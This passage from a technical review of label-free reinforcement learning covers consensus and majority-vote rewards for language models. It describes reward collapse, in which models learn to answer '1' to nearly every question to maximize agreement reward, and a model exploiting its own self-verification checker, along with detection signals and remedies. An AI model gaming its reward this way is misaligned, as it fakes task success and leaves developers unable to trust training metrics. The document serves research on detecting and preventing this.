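*Don't Peek at the Answer* reports a similar collapse in Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which was trained on 7,500 MATH problems. Its average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996, while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. (The maximum reward was apparently 2, with one point for matching the majority and one for a readable answer.) Over the last 50 steps, the model answered 1 to almost every question. That was the right answer to about 2.4% of the questions, which accounts for its remaining accuracy.

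A model can still reason sensibly after this kind of collapse. In one example from the same work, a model trained on majority votes had to add the positions of a graph's two vertical asymptotes. It correctly found −2/3 and −1, added them to get −5/3, and then gave 1 as its final answer.

The decline can also be much milder. Over ten passes through the same problems, Qwen3-14B-Base's score rose from 76.3% to a peak of 79.8%, then fell to 75.1%, slightly below where it started. A developer looking for a sudden crash would have missed this decline.

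### Why a constant answer earns full reward

A consensus reward compares each sample only with other samples for the same question. A model earns the highest possible average reward, 1, whenever all its samples for each question agree. A model that is always right does this, but so does one that answers "1" to every question. Shafayat and colleagues point out that a constant answer is therefore an optimal policy under this reward. It earns the same reward as being right every time and can be much easier to learn.

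*Don't Peek at the Answer* shows why with a simple model of how the network scores each possible answer k to a question x:

score of k = wₖ · h(x) + bₖ

Here h(x) is the network's internal state when it reaches the answer, and wₖ and bₖ are the same for every question. When answer k wins a vote, the update raises bₖ, which makes k more likely on all other questions. If the answer 1 wins slightly more often than other answers in one batch, it is more likely at the start of the next. Once nearly every sample answers 1, any sample that gives another answer loses the vote and gets a negative advantage. Once every sample agrees, nothing moves the model back toward other answers.

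A KL penalty gives less protection than one might expect, because it is summed over the tokens in a response. Changing the answer affects far fewer tokens than changing the reasoning, so the model can increase agreement with the smallest penalty by keeping its reasoning and replacing the answer, as in the asymptote example.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) generalises the argument. Every question pushes on a parameter that moves all answers in the same way, for example towards a preferred value, while a parameter that affects only one question is pushed by that question alone. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse in the paper's experiments, and adding it back caused collapse. But in forecasts of real training runs, the theory underestimated collapse and was right no more often than a rule that always predicted collapse.

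Switching to a constant answer can increase the reward more on hard questions, where a model's samples agree less. If 90% of the samples for a question already agree, the switch can raise the average reward by at most 0.1. If only 30% agree, the maximum gain is 0.7. Shafayat and colleagues conjecture that on hard data, it is easier for a model to abandon its existing knowledge than to learn to solve the problems.

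Their results fit this. Accuracy peaked during the first pass through DAPO, while training on MATH remained stable for about two passes. They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-14B-Base on the easiest third of DAPO. Neither model collapsed in the same amount of training, although the researchers warn that more training might still have caused collapse. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the reward quickly rose to about 0.9 and stayed there, so giving the same answer to every question could have raised it only slightly. The easy set was also smaller, but other models have collapsed on far fewer than its roughly 5,800 questions.

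### Tuning changes when collapse happens

He and colleagues tested whether better settings could prevent collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with 64 questions per step and eight samples per question, so one pass took about 270 steps. They then changed one setting at a time:

| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| Sampling temperature | At 0.6 or 0.8, label accuracy became unstable. At 1.2, training stayed stable for longer but reached a lower peak than at 1.0 |
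| Updates per round of sampling | One update was the most stable. With 64, the model collapsed within 20 steps |
| KL penalty of 0.005 | Delayed collapse by about 40 steps |
| Samples per question | With 32, the model collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16 within 220. With eight or fewer, it stayed stable for the whole pass |

With 64 updates per round of sampling, most updates use answers from an outdated version of the model. Twenty steps also contain 1,280 updates, so part of the speed comes from updating more often. In a more extreme test, the researchers sampled answers to 1,024 questions once and made 1,024 updates from them. Agreement reached 100%, and accuracy on all three test benchmarks fell to zero.

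The result for the number of samples is more surprising, because a larger vote gives a steadier label. The researchers suggest that a larger vote also strengthens the majority's signal, so the model sharpens faster. A developer who draws more samples to improve the labels may therefore have to stop training earlier.

Nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. When the team combined the most stable choices and kept training, the model still collapsed at about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. This is good evidence that, for this model and dataset, tuning can delay collapse but not prevent it. The team did not repeat the full set of tests on larger models.

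### Why small training sets last longer

The number of training questions made a bigger difference. He and colleagues trained the same model on random subsets of DAPO, with 32 questions per step for 600 steps. Training stayed stable on sets of 32 and 128 questions but collapsed on sets of 512 or more. They used three random seeds for each of the three smallest sizes, and none of the 32-question runs collapsed, while all of the 512-question runs did.

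Good labels can't explain why the model didn't collapse. In the earlier run on 32 questions, nearly all the majority answers were wrong, yet it didn't collapse either, and its scores on other problems still rose.

The researchers propose that a small set of questions causes "localized overfitting", in which the model learns isolated answers without changing its general behaviour. In support, they report that the KL divergence from the starting model reached only 0.057 after 600 steps with 32 questions, and about twice that with 512. This is weak evidence, because they measured the divergence on the training questions, which doesn't show how much the model changed elsewhere. Collapse also increases divergence, so the larger figure may be a result of the collapse rather than its cause.

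Shafayat and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. With few questions, the model's votes on each one soon become unanimous, and training has nothing left to reinforce. A large set keeps supplying questions on which the votes are divided. When they trained a model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, its votes on nearly every problem ended up unanimous. Accuracy stayed high, so the answers must have differed from one problem to the next.

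The amount of repetition fits this account. Each of He and colleagues' runs made 19,200 visits to questions in total. In the smallest set, each question came up 600 times, which gave the model plenty of time to settle on a separate answer for each. With 512 questions, each came up about 38 times, and with 16,384, only once or twice. The shared-parameter theory also predicts more collapse in larger sets, because more questions contribute to the common push. The two explanations are compatible, and the experiments don't show how much each contributes.

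No single size of training run is safe for every model. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 919 AIME problems for ten passes, about 570 steps, and it performed as well as it did when trained on gold labels. Rahman and colleagues' Qwen2.5-3B collapsed after 500 steps on 1,024 science questions.

Training can also do harm without causing collapse. In one test-time training run in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's single-sample accuracy on AIME 2024 barely changed, from 6.9% to 6.7%, but its pass@16 fell from 23.3% to 6.7%. After training, the model solved the same two of the 30 problems every time and never solved the others.

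### Warning signs that need no answer key

Suppose three models each answer 100 questions many times, and the right answer to three of the questions is 1:

| Model | Average vote share | Most common answer's share of all answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the right answer | 100% | 3% | 100% |
| Gives each question its own wrong answer | 100% | 1% | 0% |
| Always answers 1 | 100% | 100% | 3% |

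A model that is always right, a model that gives the same wrong answer each time it is asked a question, and a model that answers 1 to every question all earn the maximum consensus reward. A developer therefore can't tell from a jump in agreement whether the model is learning or collapsing. Comparing answers across questions identifies the model that always answers 1, but it doesn't distinguish between the other two.

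Several other measurements are possible without an answer key, and each has its own blind spot:

| Measurement | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer's share across different questions | A move towards one constant answer | A different wrong answer to each question |
| Vote share on each question | How far the model has settled | Whether it settled on the right answer |
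| How often majority answers change | When the labels are becoming fixed | Whether the fixed labels are right |
| KL divergence from the starting model | A broad change in the responses | A change in the answer tokens alone |
| Entropy, or how random the model's choice of tokens is | A sudden change in behaviour | Collapse in which entropy changes little, or changes as it would in healthy training |
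| Response length | Gibberish, or missing reasoning | Full-length reasoning followed by an unrelated answer |

The most direct way to detect whether a model has started giving the same answer regardless of the question is to measure how often its most common answer appears. A developer should do this on a fixed set of varied questions and compare the result with the starting model's, because some answers are common even without collapse. On a test with four options per question, even a perfect model will choose some letter at least 25% of the time. Randomly reordering the options makes a growing preference for one letter easier to see.

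A single pattern can dominate a model's answers while the score is still rising. Gupta and Joshi cite an audio experiment in which about two-thirds of the gain came from one template. A high share of answers with the same pattern is therefore a reason to look at them, but it doesn't prove that accuracy has fallen.

KL divergence gave a clear signal of collapse in Shafayat and colleagues' DAPO run, but in the majority-vote runs in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, the overall figure stayed low even as accuracy approached zero. Divergence rose sharply on the answer tokens and much more slowly on the reasoning tokens. The average hid the sharp rise because answers make up only a small part of each response. Measuring divergence on the answer tokens separately is an easy fix.

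Entropy is harder to interpret. It rose sharply in the DAPO run as the responses turned into gibberish, but it fell in He and colleagues' majority-vote run, faster than it did with gold labels. Gupta and Joshi advise against relying on it as a sign of healthy training.

In the DAPO run, reward and KL divergence jumped only when accuracy was already falling. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looks for an earlier signal in the flip rate, or how often the majority answers change during training. The flip rate peaked and then dropped as consensus formed, before pass@1 visibly declined. Different models had similar pass@1 scores while the flip rate was high, and the scores diverged only after it had dropped.

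A falling flip rate shows when the labels are becoming hard to change. It doesn't predict whether accuracy will rise or fall, because the flip rate also falls when a model settles on right answers. If experts have time to check only a few questions, it is better to check them at that point than after the reward has jumped.

Reading some of the responses also helps, because some errors are visible without an answer key, such as "espionage" given as a solution or −5/3 treated as equal to 1. A separate model can do some of this checking at scale. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, an evaluator judged that the reasoning supported the answer in only 50% of the majority-trained model's responses on AIME 2025, compared with 80% for a model trained without direct updates to its answer tokens. This check will still pass a wrong answer that follows from wrong reasoning.

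### Stopping early with a few labels

A developer who has some gold labels can measure accuracy directly. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 174 questions, and tested the model on them throughout training. Accuracy peaked at almost the same step on these questions as on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC. Stopping at the peak on the held-out questions therefore gave close to the best result on all the other tests.

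The developer needs to save the model at regular intervals, because a peak in accuracy is visible only after accuracy has begun to fall. The developer can then go back to the best saved version.

A small set of labelled questions is enough to detect a crash but may miss a slow decline. If a model gets about 77% of 174 questions right, the 95% interval is roughly 6 points either way. Qwen3-14B-Base's fall from 79.8% to 75.1% would be hard to distinguish from chance on a set that size, although using the same questions at each checkpoint helps. With the 5,000 validation questions the researchers used, the interval is about 1 point either way. Choosing the best of many checkpoints also favours lucky scores, so the developer needs other labelled questions to estimate the chosen model's accuracy.

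Published results often depend on labels in this way. For the methods that collapsed late in training, *Don't Peek at the Answer* reports the checkpoint that did best on the validation set. Someone without labels might have ended up with a much worse model. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both the best checkpoint and the final one.

For a task that people can't check, the available labels will probably come from easier questions. These labels can still help detect a model that gives the same answer to every question, because that would ruin accuracy on easy and hard questions alike. They are much less useful for detecting wrong answers that the model has learned to repeat only on the hard questions.

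In the earlier example of 100 questions, the model's most likely answer is right on 70 and wrong on 30. If all the labelled questions resemble the 70, pure sharpening raises the validation score from 60% towards 100%, while the share of right samples on the other 30 falls from 10% towards zero. A developer relying on that score would continue training even as it removed the last right answers to the hard questions.

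Choosing the number of steps from a similar task with known answers is also risky. If hard data does cause collapse sooner, a limit that works on the easier task will be too late on the harder one. Step counts also can't be compared directly across experiments. Shafayat and colleagues used 16 questions per step, He and colleagues usually used 64, and *Don't Peek at the Answer* used 128. A developer could set the limit well before the point where training collapsed on the similar task, but would give up some of the gain and still have no guarantee of avoiding collapse.

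The safest use of expert time is to label a few questions at the target level, even if each takes days. Experts could choose the questions at random before training and check the model's answers several times during training. Thirty questions won't measure accuracy precisely, but they can show whether right answers are disappearing. The labels could also be used for training. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that gold labels for well-chosen questions greatly reduced collapse. However, any question used in training can no longer serve as an independent check.

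### Using collapse to compare starting models

Some models can train on a consensus reward much longer than others before they collapse. In He and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, while a version fine-tuned beforehand on worked responses improved at first and collapsed later. Qwen2.5-1.5B failed by about step 200. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a Qwen model previously trained on long reasoning, reward accuracy stayed above 80% throughout.

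The researchers measure this difference with what they call the Model Collapse Step. They train a model with a consensus reward and record the step at which reward accuracy (100% minus the reward error rate) falls below 1%. A model that collapses later should gain more from ordinary training with gold labels.

They tested this on seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. Models that collapsed later generally gained more on AIME 2024 from one pass through DAPO with gold labels. How late a model collapsed predicted those gains better than the difference between its pass@256 and pass@1 before training. With settings chosen to bring on collapse quickly, the seven models needed 662 steps and about 1.19 billion tokens in total, while training them all with gold labels would take about 6.66 billion tokens.

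The correlation is based on only seven models. Three collapsed after 14 to 22 steps and the other four after 112 to 195. The correlation could therefore come mainly from the large difference between these two groups, and it could be much less reliable for choosing between two models in the same group.

He and colleagues also say the measure needs no gold labels, but they define reward accuracy by comparing each consensus reward with the gold one. Finding the collapse step therefore requires labels, even though training doesn't. The 1% threshold can also fail. If a model always answers 1, and 1 is the right answer to 2.4% of the questions, reward accuracy stops falling at 2.4% and never crosses the threshold.

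A developer could compute Model Collapse Step on labelled problems and use it to choose a starting model for an unlabelled task, assuming the ranking of models carries over. A label-free version might record when one answer makes up, say, 90% of answers across different questions. This seems a reasonable way to detect a constant answer, but He and colleagues did not test whether it predicts later gains. Neither version is suitable for deciding when to stop a particular run, because the collapse step changes with the training settings and accuracy usually peaks well before reward accuracy gets close to zero.

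## Filtering, freezing and correcting the labels

Stopping early limits the damage from wrong labels but doesn't correct them. Researchers have proposed many ways to improve the labels or weaken their effect, but most address only one failure. For example, a rule that discards close votes still keeps a wrong answer that receives every vote.

| What goes wrong | Remedies | New information about which answers are right |
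|---|---|---|
| A thin majority wins by luck | Abstain, add negative labels, or give close votes less weight | None |
| The model and its labels change together | Frozen labels, a slowly changing teacher, paraphrases, or no direct training on the answer | None |
| The starting model reasons too poorly to benefit | Fine-tune it on worked reasoning first | Some, before the consensus training begins |
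| A wrong answer has a large majority | Run code, check a proof, or verify each answer separately | Some, if the check doesn't repeat the mistake |

### Abstaining on thin majorities

Yan and colleagues propose SCRL (selective-complementary reinforcement learning), which rewards the top answer only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. If there are 32 votes, the top answer needs at least 12 and a lead of at least five. If it falls short, the question has no positive label.

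SCRL also gives some answers a negative label, on the theory that a wrong answer is easier to recognise than the right one. An answer gets a negative label if it has less than 12.5% of the votes and the attempts that reached it were at least as uncertain as the average attempt at that question. An attempt's uncertainty is the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. The uncertainty condition prevents a rare answer from getting a negative label if the model reached it with confidence.

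In the earlier group of 16 samples, the right answer, 1/2, had only four votes (25%), so SCRL would withhold the positive label. The four answers with one vote each could get negative labels. If they all did, GRPO would give each of them an advantage of −1.73 and each sample that answered 1/2, 1/3, 2/3 or 1/4 an advantage of +0.58, leaving out a small term that favours certainty. The update would therefore favour the right answer and its main wrong rivals equally, and separating them would depend on later votes.

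Yan and colleagues trained models on the questions of each benchmark without the answers. With 32 votes per question, pass@1 after training was:

| Model and method | AIME 2025 | AMC | MATH-500 | Minerva | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, TTRL | 2.6% | 39.4% | 66.9% | 31.6% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SCRL | 8.4% | 41.5% | 68.2% | 29.5% | 25.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, TTRL | 16.8% | 65.7% | 85.7% | 14.5% | 25.5% |
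| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, SCRL | 26.9% | 66.9% | 85.6% | 41.6% | 25.4% |

SCRL's average lead over TTRL on the 7B model is 7.7 points, but most of it comes from Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems on which TTRL's training broke down. Without Minerva, the lead is 2.8 points. The gain on AIME 2025 is large in percentage terms, but the test has 30 problems, so the gain amounts to about three more correct answers per attempt at the test.

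Abstaining alone doesn't seem to be enough. After training without the negative labels, Qwen2.5-3B scored 1.2% on AIME 2025, slightly below the 1.9% it scored before any training. It scored 3.9% when the negative labels were kept but every majority answer was rewarded. On the easier AMC problems, rewarding every majority answer did as well as the full method, presumably because more of those answers were right.

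The negative labels were almost always correct on AMC, but this was easy to achieve because Qwen2.5-3B got only 23% of its attempts at AMC right before training, so a rare answer was likely to be wrong. Such labels can still help training, and SCRL also kept more right answers among the samples than TTRL did. After training on AIME 2025, the model's pass@16 on AMC was 60.2% with SCRL and 54.2% with TTRL, down from 67.5% before training.

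The 3B model's lower score on Minerva shows a drawback of strict thresholds. Yan and colleagues explain that the model lacked the physics knowledge for many of these problems, so its answers were scattered. Differences in rounding and notation also split the votes for the right answer. SCRL then abstained so often that the model had few positive labels to learn from. A developer with a task like this should improve the program that merges equivalent answers before raising the threshold.

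### Giving close votes less weight

A developer can also keep every question and train more cautiously on the close votes. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* does this with a method called PC-Dr.DPO. It trains on pairs, each with one attempt that matches the label and one that doesn't. Let ν be a number between 0 and 1 for how far the model has already moved towards the matching attempt. Within each question, a pair's weight is proportional to

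ν^(1/β), where β = β₀ × (the majority's share of the votes)

A small vote share makes β small, which shifts the weight to pairs the model already ranks in agreement with the label. The push from each pair is proportional to 1 − ν, which is smaller for these pairs, so the whole update becomes smaller. Suppose β₀ is 1 and a question has two pairs, with ν at 0.6 and 0.4. With a vote share of 80%, the first pair gets 62% of the weight. With a share of 20%, it gets 88%, and the upper limit on the size of the update falls by about 11%. In this example, the method reduces the effect of weak labels only slightly, which is much less drastic than discarding them.

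PC-Dr.DPO matched or beat the strongest of three label-free methods in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark: 18 clear wins, four ties and two cases in which every method collapsed. The researchers compared final checkpoints after a fixed amount of training, which is a fairer test than using gold labels to pick each method's best checkpoint. The vote-share weighting mattered more on AMC than on MATH-500. On AMC, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 45.8% with the weighting and 42.0% with a constant β, while on MATH-500 the scores were 73.3% and 72.3%.

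*Beyond Majority Voting* handles close votes differently. Its method, SCOPE, divides the attempts at a question into subgroups and gives each subgroup its own label. It chooses each label by drawing a random sample from all the attempts and weighting their votes by the model's confidence. The subgroups often get different labels when the vote is close, so more than one answer can earn reward. A lopsided vote still gives nearly all of them the same label, even if that label is wrong. SCOPE raised Qwen3-8B's average on four mathematics benchmarks to 62.2%, compared with 58.2% for TTRL.

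### Why confident mistakes pass the filter

The simplest filter keeps the questions with the largest majorities. Shafayat and colleagues used vote share, which needs no answer key, to pick out the easiest third of DAPO. Training on that third delayed or avoided the collapse they saw when training on the full set.

In the earlier audit of 300 questions, keeping only majorities with at least 75% of the votes would leave 120 questions and cut the label error rate from 15% to 5%. Six wrong labels would remain, and these are the errors with the highest vote shares.

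On harder questions, far more wrong labels can get through. In Bahuguna's test on GPQA, the same filter would have reduced Qwen2.5-7B's label error rate from about 63% to 47%, but it would have raised Llama-3-8B's slightly, from 69% to 71%. A vote-share filter therefore works to the extent that large majorities are more accurate on the questions at hand, which only an audit can establish.

The filter also discards questions the model is undecided on, where a correct label would teach it the most. This makes training more stable but gives up much of the possible gain.

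### Freezing the labels

Freezing the labels removes the incentive to give a constant answer, because a model that answers 1 to every question would earn a reward only where the stored label is 1. Freezing also makes the initial mistakes permanent. A model that learned every frozen label would be exactly as accurate on those questions as its original majority vote.

Shafayat and colleagues trained models with both frozen and live labels, and found that frozen labels gave more stable training with similar accuracy. Wilson and colleagues seem to conclude the opposite, that the labels must come from the current model. They took the responses their model gave at step 20 of training with live labels, and labelled them once with the current model's majority answers and once with the untrained model's. The two sets were almost equally accurate, at 35% and 33%, but the frozen labels delivered only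 63% of the gold update, while the live labels delivered 98%.

The two results are easier to reconcile if we separate an update's size from its direction. Wilson and colleagues report misdirection of 0.29 with frozen labels and 0.24 with live ones, which give cosines with the gold update of about 0.91 and 0.97. The frozen labels therefore mainly reduced the update's size. This acts like a lower learning rate, and the optimiser can partly make up for it. A run with frozen labels could learn more slowly and still end with similar accuracy. Wilson and colleagues measured one update and didn't train a model on frozen labels, so their result is weak evidence against freezing labels.

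A third case comes from outside language models. In *Learning via Self-Consistency for Diffusion-based Video Reasoning*, Ni, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained MiniMax-H3, a 33-billion-parameter model that answers a visual question by generating a video. To solve a maze, for example, it shows a figure moving from start to goal. In another task, it paints a described object red, and a program extracts the red area, called a mask.

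The researchers feared that if the labels changed during reinforcement learning, the model would learn to paint nothing, since empty masks agree perfectly. They therefore fixed the labels beforehand. They first fine-tuned the model on its original consensus, then used the improved model to make ten videos per question and took a vote among them to produce each label. During reinforcement learning, they rewarded each attempt for agreeing with the stored label.

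The share of single attempts that solved the maze rose from 59.1% to 66.1% after fine-tuning and 95.6% after reinforcement learning. Training with a reward based on the true rules of the maze reached 98.9% under the same settings. The original model's vote over ten attempts was right 82.2% of the time, so training did more than teach the model to match that vote in one attempt. But the results are compared only with the original model and the true reward, so we can't tell how much of the success came from freezing.

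| Source | What it compared | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafayat and colleagues | Frozen and live labels | Full training runs | Similar accuracy, with more stability from frozen labels |
| Wilson and colleagues | Frozen and live labels | One update at step 20 | 63% of the gold update against 98% |
| Ni and colleagues | Fixed labels and a true reward | Full training on video mazes | 95.6% against 98.9% |

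Fixed labels were less reliable on the painting task. Even when a pixel was painted in all ten videos, it lay inside the right object only 64.6% of the time. Freezing a wrong label preserves the error for the whole run.

PC-Dr.DPO freezes labels one question at a time. The first time all attempts at a question agree, it stores them. If a later majority disagrees with the stored answer, it trains on the stored attempts instead. Removing this step lowered Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy on MATH-500 from 58.4% to 56.3%. But if the first unanimous answer is wrong, this rule will block a later correction.

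### Slow teachers and paraphrased questions

*Co-rewarding* describes a method between live and frozen labels. In one version, the labels come from a teacher, a copy of the model whose parameters are slowly updated towards those of the model being trained. If the teacher keeps 99% of its own parameters at each step and takes 1% from the trained model, its original parameters still make up half the mixture after 69 steps. A chance majority in one batch has little effect on the next batch's labels, but the labels can still improve as the model does. If the trained model collapses, the teacher can also collapse, but later.

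The other version rewards agreement across paraphrases. In He and colleagues' summary, an attempt earns one point for matching the majority answer to the original question and another for matching the majority answer to a reworded version. An answer that depends on a quirk of wording loses one of the two points, but a mistake that persists under rewording still earns both, as does giving the same answer to every question.

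The evidence on paraphrases is mixed. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Qwen3-8B averaged 52.5% with the paraphrase method and 58.2% with TTRL. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, the paraphrase method beat a plain majority vote on one of three models. When training was extended to ten passes through the data, the method's outputs became increasingly random instead of converging on one answer.

### Leaving the answer out of the update

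*Don't Peek at the Answer* proposes a more direct remedy, called OM-GRPO (outcome-masked GRPO). The vote still determines each attempt's reward, but the update excludes the tokens of the final answer and applies only to the reasoning and the formatting around the answer. The model can no longer raise its reward by learning to write "1" at the end of every solution, because training never directly reinforces that token.

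The method also changes the reward. The reward for each answer is its share of the votes, and extra votes come from comparisons in which the model takes two of its own solutions side by side and writes a short final answer without solving the problem again. Eight attempts give 56 ordered pairs, which bring the pool to 64 answers. The comparisons made each training step 37% longer. Sampling 64 full solutions instead took nearly four times as long as the comparisons and gave a slightly lower average score.

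The researchers trained three models on MATH problems and averaged their scores over nine benchmarks, including programming and general knowledge:

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.0% | 28.0% | 29.5% |
| Majority vote | 32.6% | 30.9% | 41.4% |
| Agreement across paraphrases | 34.7% | 30.5% | 41.3% |
| OM-GRPO | 35.2% | 31.2% | 43.3% |
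| Gold labels | 35.6% | 31.5% | 43.9% |

For every model, OM-GRPO scored within a point of training with gold labels. The table uses the best checkpoints of the methods that collapsed, which a developer without labels could not identify, so that developer would see a larger advantage for OM-GRPO than these figures suggest. OM-GRPO stayed stable for ten passes through the data, but collapse returned as soon as the researchers removed the mask.

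With a partial mask, training remained stable when the answer tokens received a quarter of the normal direct push from the reward, deteriorated slowly at half, and collapsed quickly at three quarters. This is good evidence that the model learns the shortcut through the answer tokens, at least in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

Masking doesn't correct the labels, though. If most attempts reach the same wrong answer by the same faulty method, OM-GRPO reinforces the method. That could be worse for someone reading the solutions, since a wrong answer is harder to spot when the reasoning supports it than when it is an unrelated "1" at the end.

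### Preparing a weak model

Some models gain nothing from a consensus reward, no matter how carefully a developer handles the labels. To find out why, Rahman and colleagues trained models on eight mathematics questions with gold labels. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct came within 1% of its maximum reward after 55 steps, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps and improved much more on new problems. Llama's solutions were more varied than Qwen's, so memorisation is a more likely explanation for its failure than a lack of variety.

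To separate the effects of the pretraining and fine-tuning that made a consensus reward work for Llama-3.2-3B, the team fine-tuned the base model on 43,500 problems, with either the full reasoning or only the final solution, and did so with and without the pretraining. Training with a majority-vote reward then gave these results:

| Preparation | Fine-tuned on full reasoning | Fine-tuned on final solutions only |
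|---|---|---|
| No extra pretraining | Modest gains | Flat or worse |
| 52 billion tokens of mathematics | Largest gains | No substantial gain |

Including full reasoning in the fine-tuning data produced the improvement, and the extra pretraining increased it. The data with full reasoning contained about four times as many tokens as the data without it, but both amounts were tiny compared with the 52 billion tokens of pretraining, which had little effect without the reasoning. The ready-made Instruct model, which had gone through much more general fine-tuning, did not improve.

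The checked solutions used for fine-tuning are outside information, but unlike an answer key for the target task, they can come from problems easier than that task. The experiment used mathematics at every stage, so it doesn't show how well reasoning learned on checkable problems prepares a model for a field with no checkable problems.

A developer can use the same result as an early test. If the reward rises sharply within a few dozen steps while accuracy on some labelled questions stays flat, more training is unlikely to help. In that case, Rahman and colleagues advise using the computation to prepare the model instead.

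### Evidence from outside the vote

Training needs evidence other than answer counts to overturn a confident wrong majority. Suppose 12 of 16 attempts give the same wrong answer, three give the right one and one gives something else. A consensus reward has a Youden's index J of −0.92 on this question, so it pushes the model strongly towards the wrong answer. A check that accepts 90% of right attempts and 20% of wrong ones has a J of 0.7, so it pushes the model towards the right answer despite making many mistakes.

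Using the same check to filter the vote is less reliable. On average, the check would pass 2.7 of the three right attempts and 2.4 of the 12 wrong ones that agree, so the right answer would win only narrowly. If the check tends to accept or reject all 12 together because they make the same mistake, the wrong answer will still win whenever it accepts them.

Running code can supply such evidence. A program can substitute a proposed solution back into an equation, count the cases in a combinatorics problem, or simulate a process. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) brings this kind of evidence into TTRL, and Wilson and colleagues cite it among the responses to wrong consensus. The program has to test the answer independently, because a wrong answer will pass if the code repeats the model's misreading of the question.

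A formal proof checker is stricter, but it doesn't check whether the formal statement means the same as the original question, so someone still has to check the translation. He et al. argue that checks like these have a lasting advantage over a consensus reward, because a program that executes code or verifies a proof stays equally reliable as the model improves. They also point to methods that take labels from text written by people instead of the model's own answers, for example by rewarding a model for predicting the next word. However, these labels don't directly settle an unanswered research question.

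When no program can check an answer, the model itself might be able to, if checking is easier than solving. He et al. tested this idea on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Checking a combination takes one line of arithmetic, which is easier than searching for one. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles. Each model wrote solutions and then, given a second prompt, judged whether each one was correct.

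The paper is unclear about what was used as the reward. It says that a ground-truth scoring function determined whether each expression reached the target, but it also calls the model's own verdict the reward "used during training". The second description fits the results better. The paper has a separate comparison run trained on the true score, and it reports that the accuracy of the self-verification reward dropped at around step 200 as the model began to exploit its own checker. Neither would make sense if the true score had been the reward in the main run. The scoring function probably measured accuracy.

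On that reading, the results are encouraging. The reward's accuracy recovered after the drop and stayed above 50%, the true success rate kept rising, and both models did better than when they were rewarded for confidence. But accuracy above 50% only means the reward matched the true score more often than a coin toss would. The experiment also had no majority-vote run, so it doesn't show that self-verification beats voting.

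The checker's quality mattered a lot. Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned with only one of two verification prompts, while the instruction-tuned version learned with both and improved from just above 60% to over 80%. Countdown is close to the best case for this approach because the check is simple arithmetic that a short program could do perfectly. When a model's mistake comes from a false belief, the model will probably hold the same belief when it checks the answer.

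### An order of use

For a developer with a new task, the evidence suggests this order:

1. Look for a check that doesn't depend on the vote, even one that covers only some of the questions or makes frequent mistakes. Use it as the reward where possible.
2. Test the starting model with a short run on similar questions with known answers. If it gains nothing, fine-tune it on checked reasoning before trying other remedies.
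3. Improve the program that merges equivalent answers, then audit the labels by vote share. If thin majorities are often wrong, withhold their positive labels and add negative ones. If large majorities are often wrong too, a filter won't help.
4. Leave the answer tokens out of the update. This costs almost nothing and has the clearest evidence against a constant answer. For a long run, add a slowly changing teacher or refresh frozen labels occasionally.
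5. Spend the remaining expert time on large majorities, which the other steps leave in place.

No experiment has tested this sequence as a whole, and the remedies may interact. For example, freezing the labels would preserve any mistakes that the filter in step 3 missed.

The fifth step is necessary because no remedy based only on the model's own outputs can tell a right answer from a wrong one when those outputs look the same. Suppose a model gives one answer 90% of the time to each of two questions, and is right on the first and wrong on the second. Its votes, confidence and answers to paraphrases could look the same for both. A rule based only on these signals would then keep both labels or reject both. Training on other questions may happen to correct the second answer, but the developer would need an expert or an independent check to know that it was wrong.

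## Tasks with no single answer to vote on

A program can easily count how many of 16 attempts at a word problem end in 108, but 16 assessments of a research argument will all be worded differently. Some may reach the same verdict for incompatible reasons, and others may accept half the argument and reject the rest. A request for advice has many good replies, and the most common one may not be the most helpful. Many of the tasks that people struggle to check also have no single answer to count.

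Researchers have tried to get a usable training signal from tasks with no single answer by grouping free-form answers that mean the same thing, and by turning each task into claims that a model can label true or false.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, propose EMPO (entropy minimized policy optimization). It samples several answers to a question and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. For mathematics, simple text rules determine the groups. For other subjects, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters compares the final answers and ignores the reasoning. Each answer's reward is the fraction of all the sampled answers that are in its group.

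Suppose a model explains 12 times why the sky is blue. Six attempts give the scattering of light by air as the cause, three give reflection from the sea, and the other three each give a different explanation. The rewards for each attempt in these groups are 0.50, 0.25 and 0.08, with a mean of 0.33 across all 12 attempts. Under GRPO, the advantages are +0.94, −0.47 and −1.41, so training discourages the reflection explanation, but less strongly than it discourages the explanations that appear only once.

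The method's name refers to semantic entropy, which measures how widely the answers are spread:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is each group's share of the attempts. H is 1.31 in the example and would be 0 if all 12 attempts agreed. EMPO trains only on questions whose H falls between two limits, because scattered answers are unreliable and near-unanimous ones could make the model overconfident.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on 18,000 questions from many subjects and tested them on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam:

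| Model size | Untrained | Untrained, with five worked examples in the prompt | EMPO | GRPO with gold labels |
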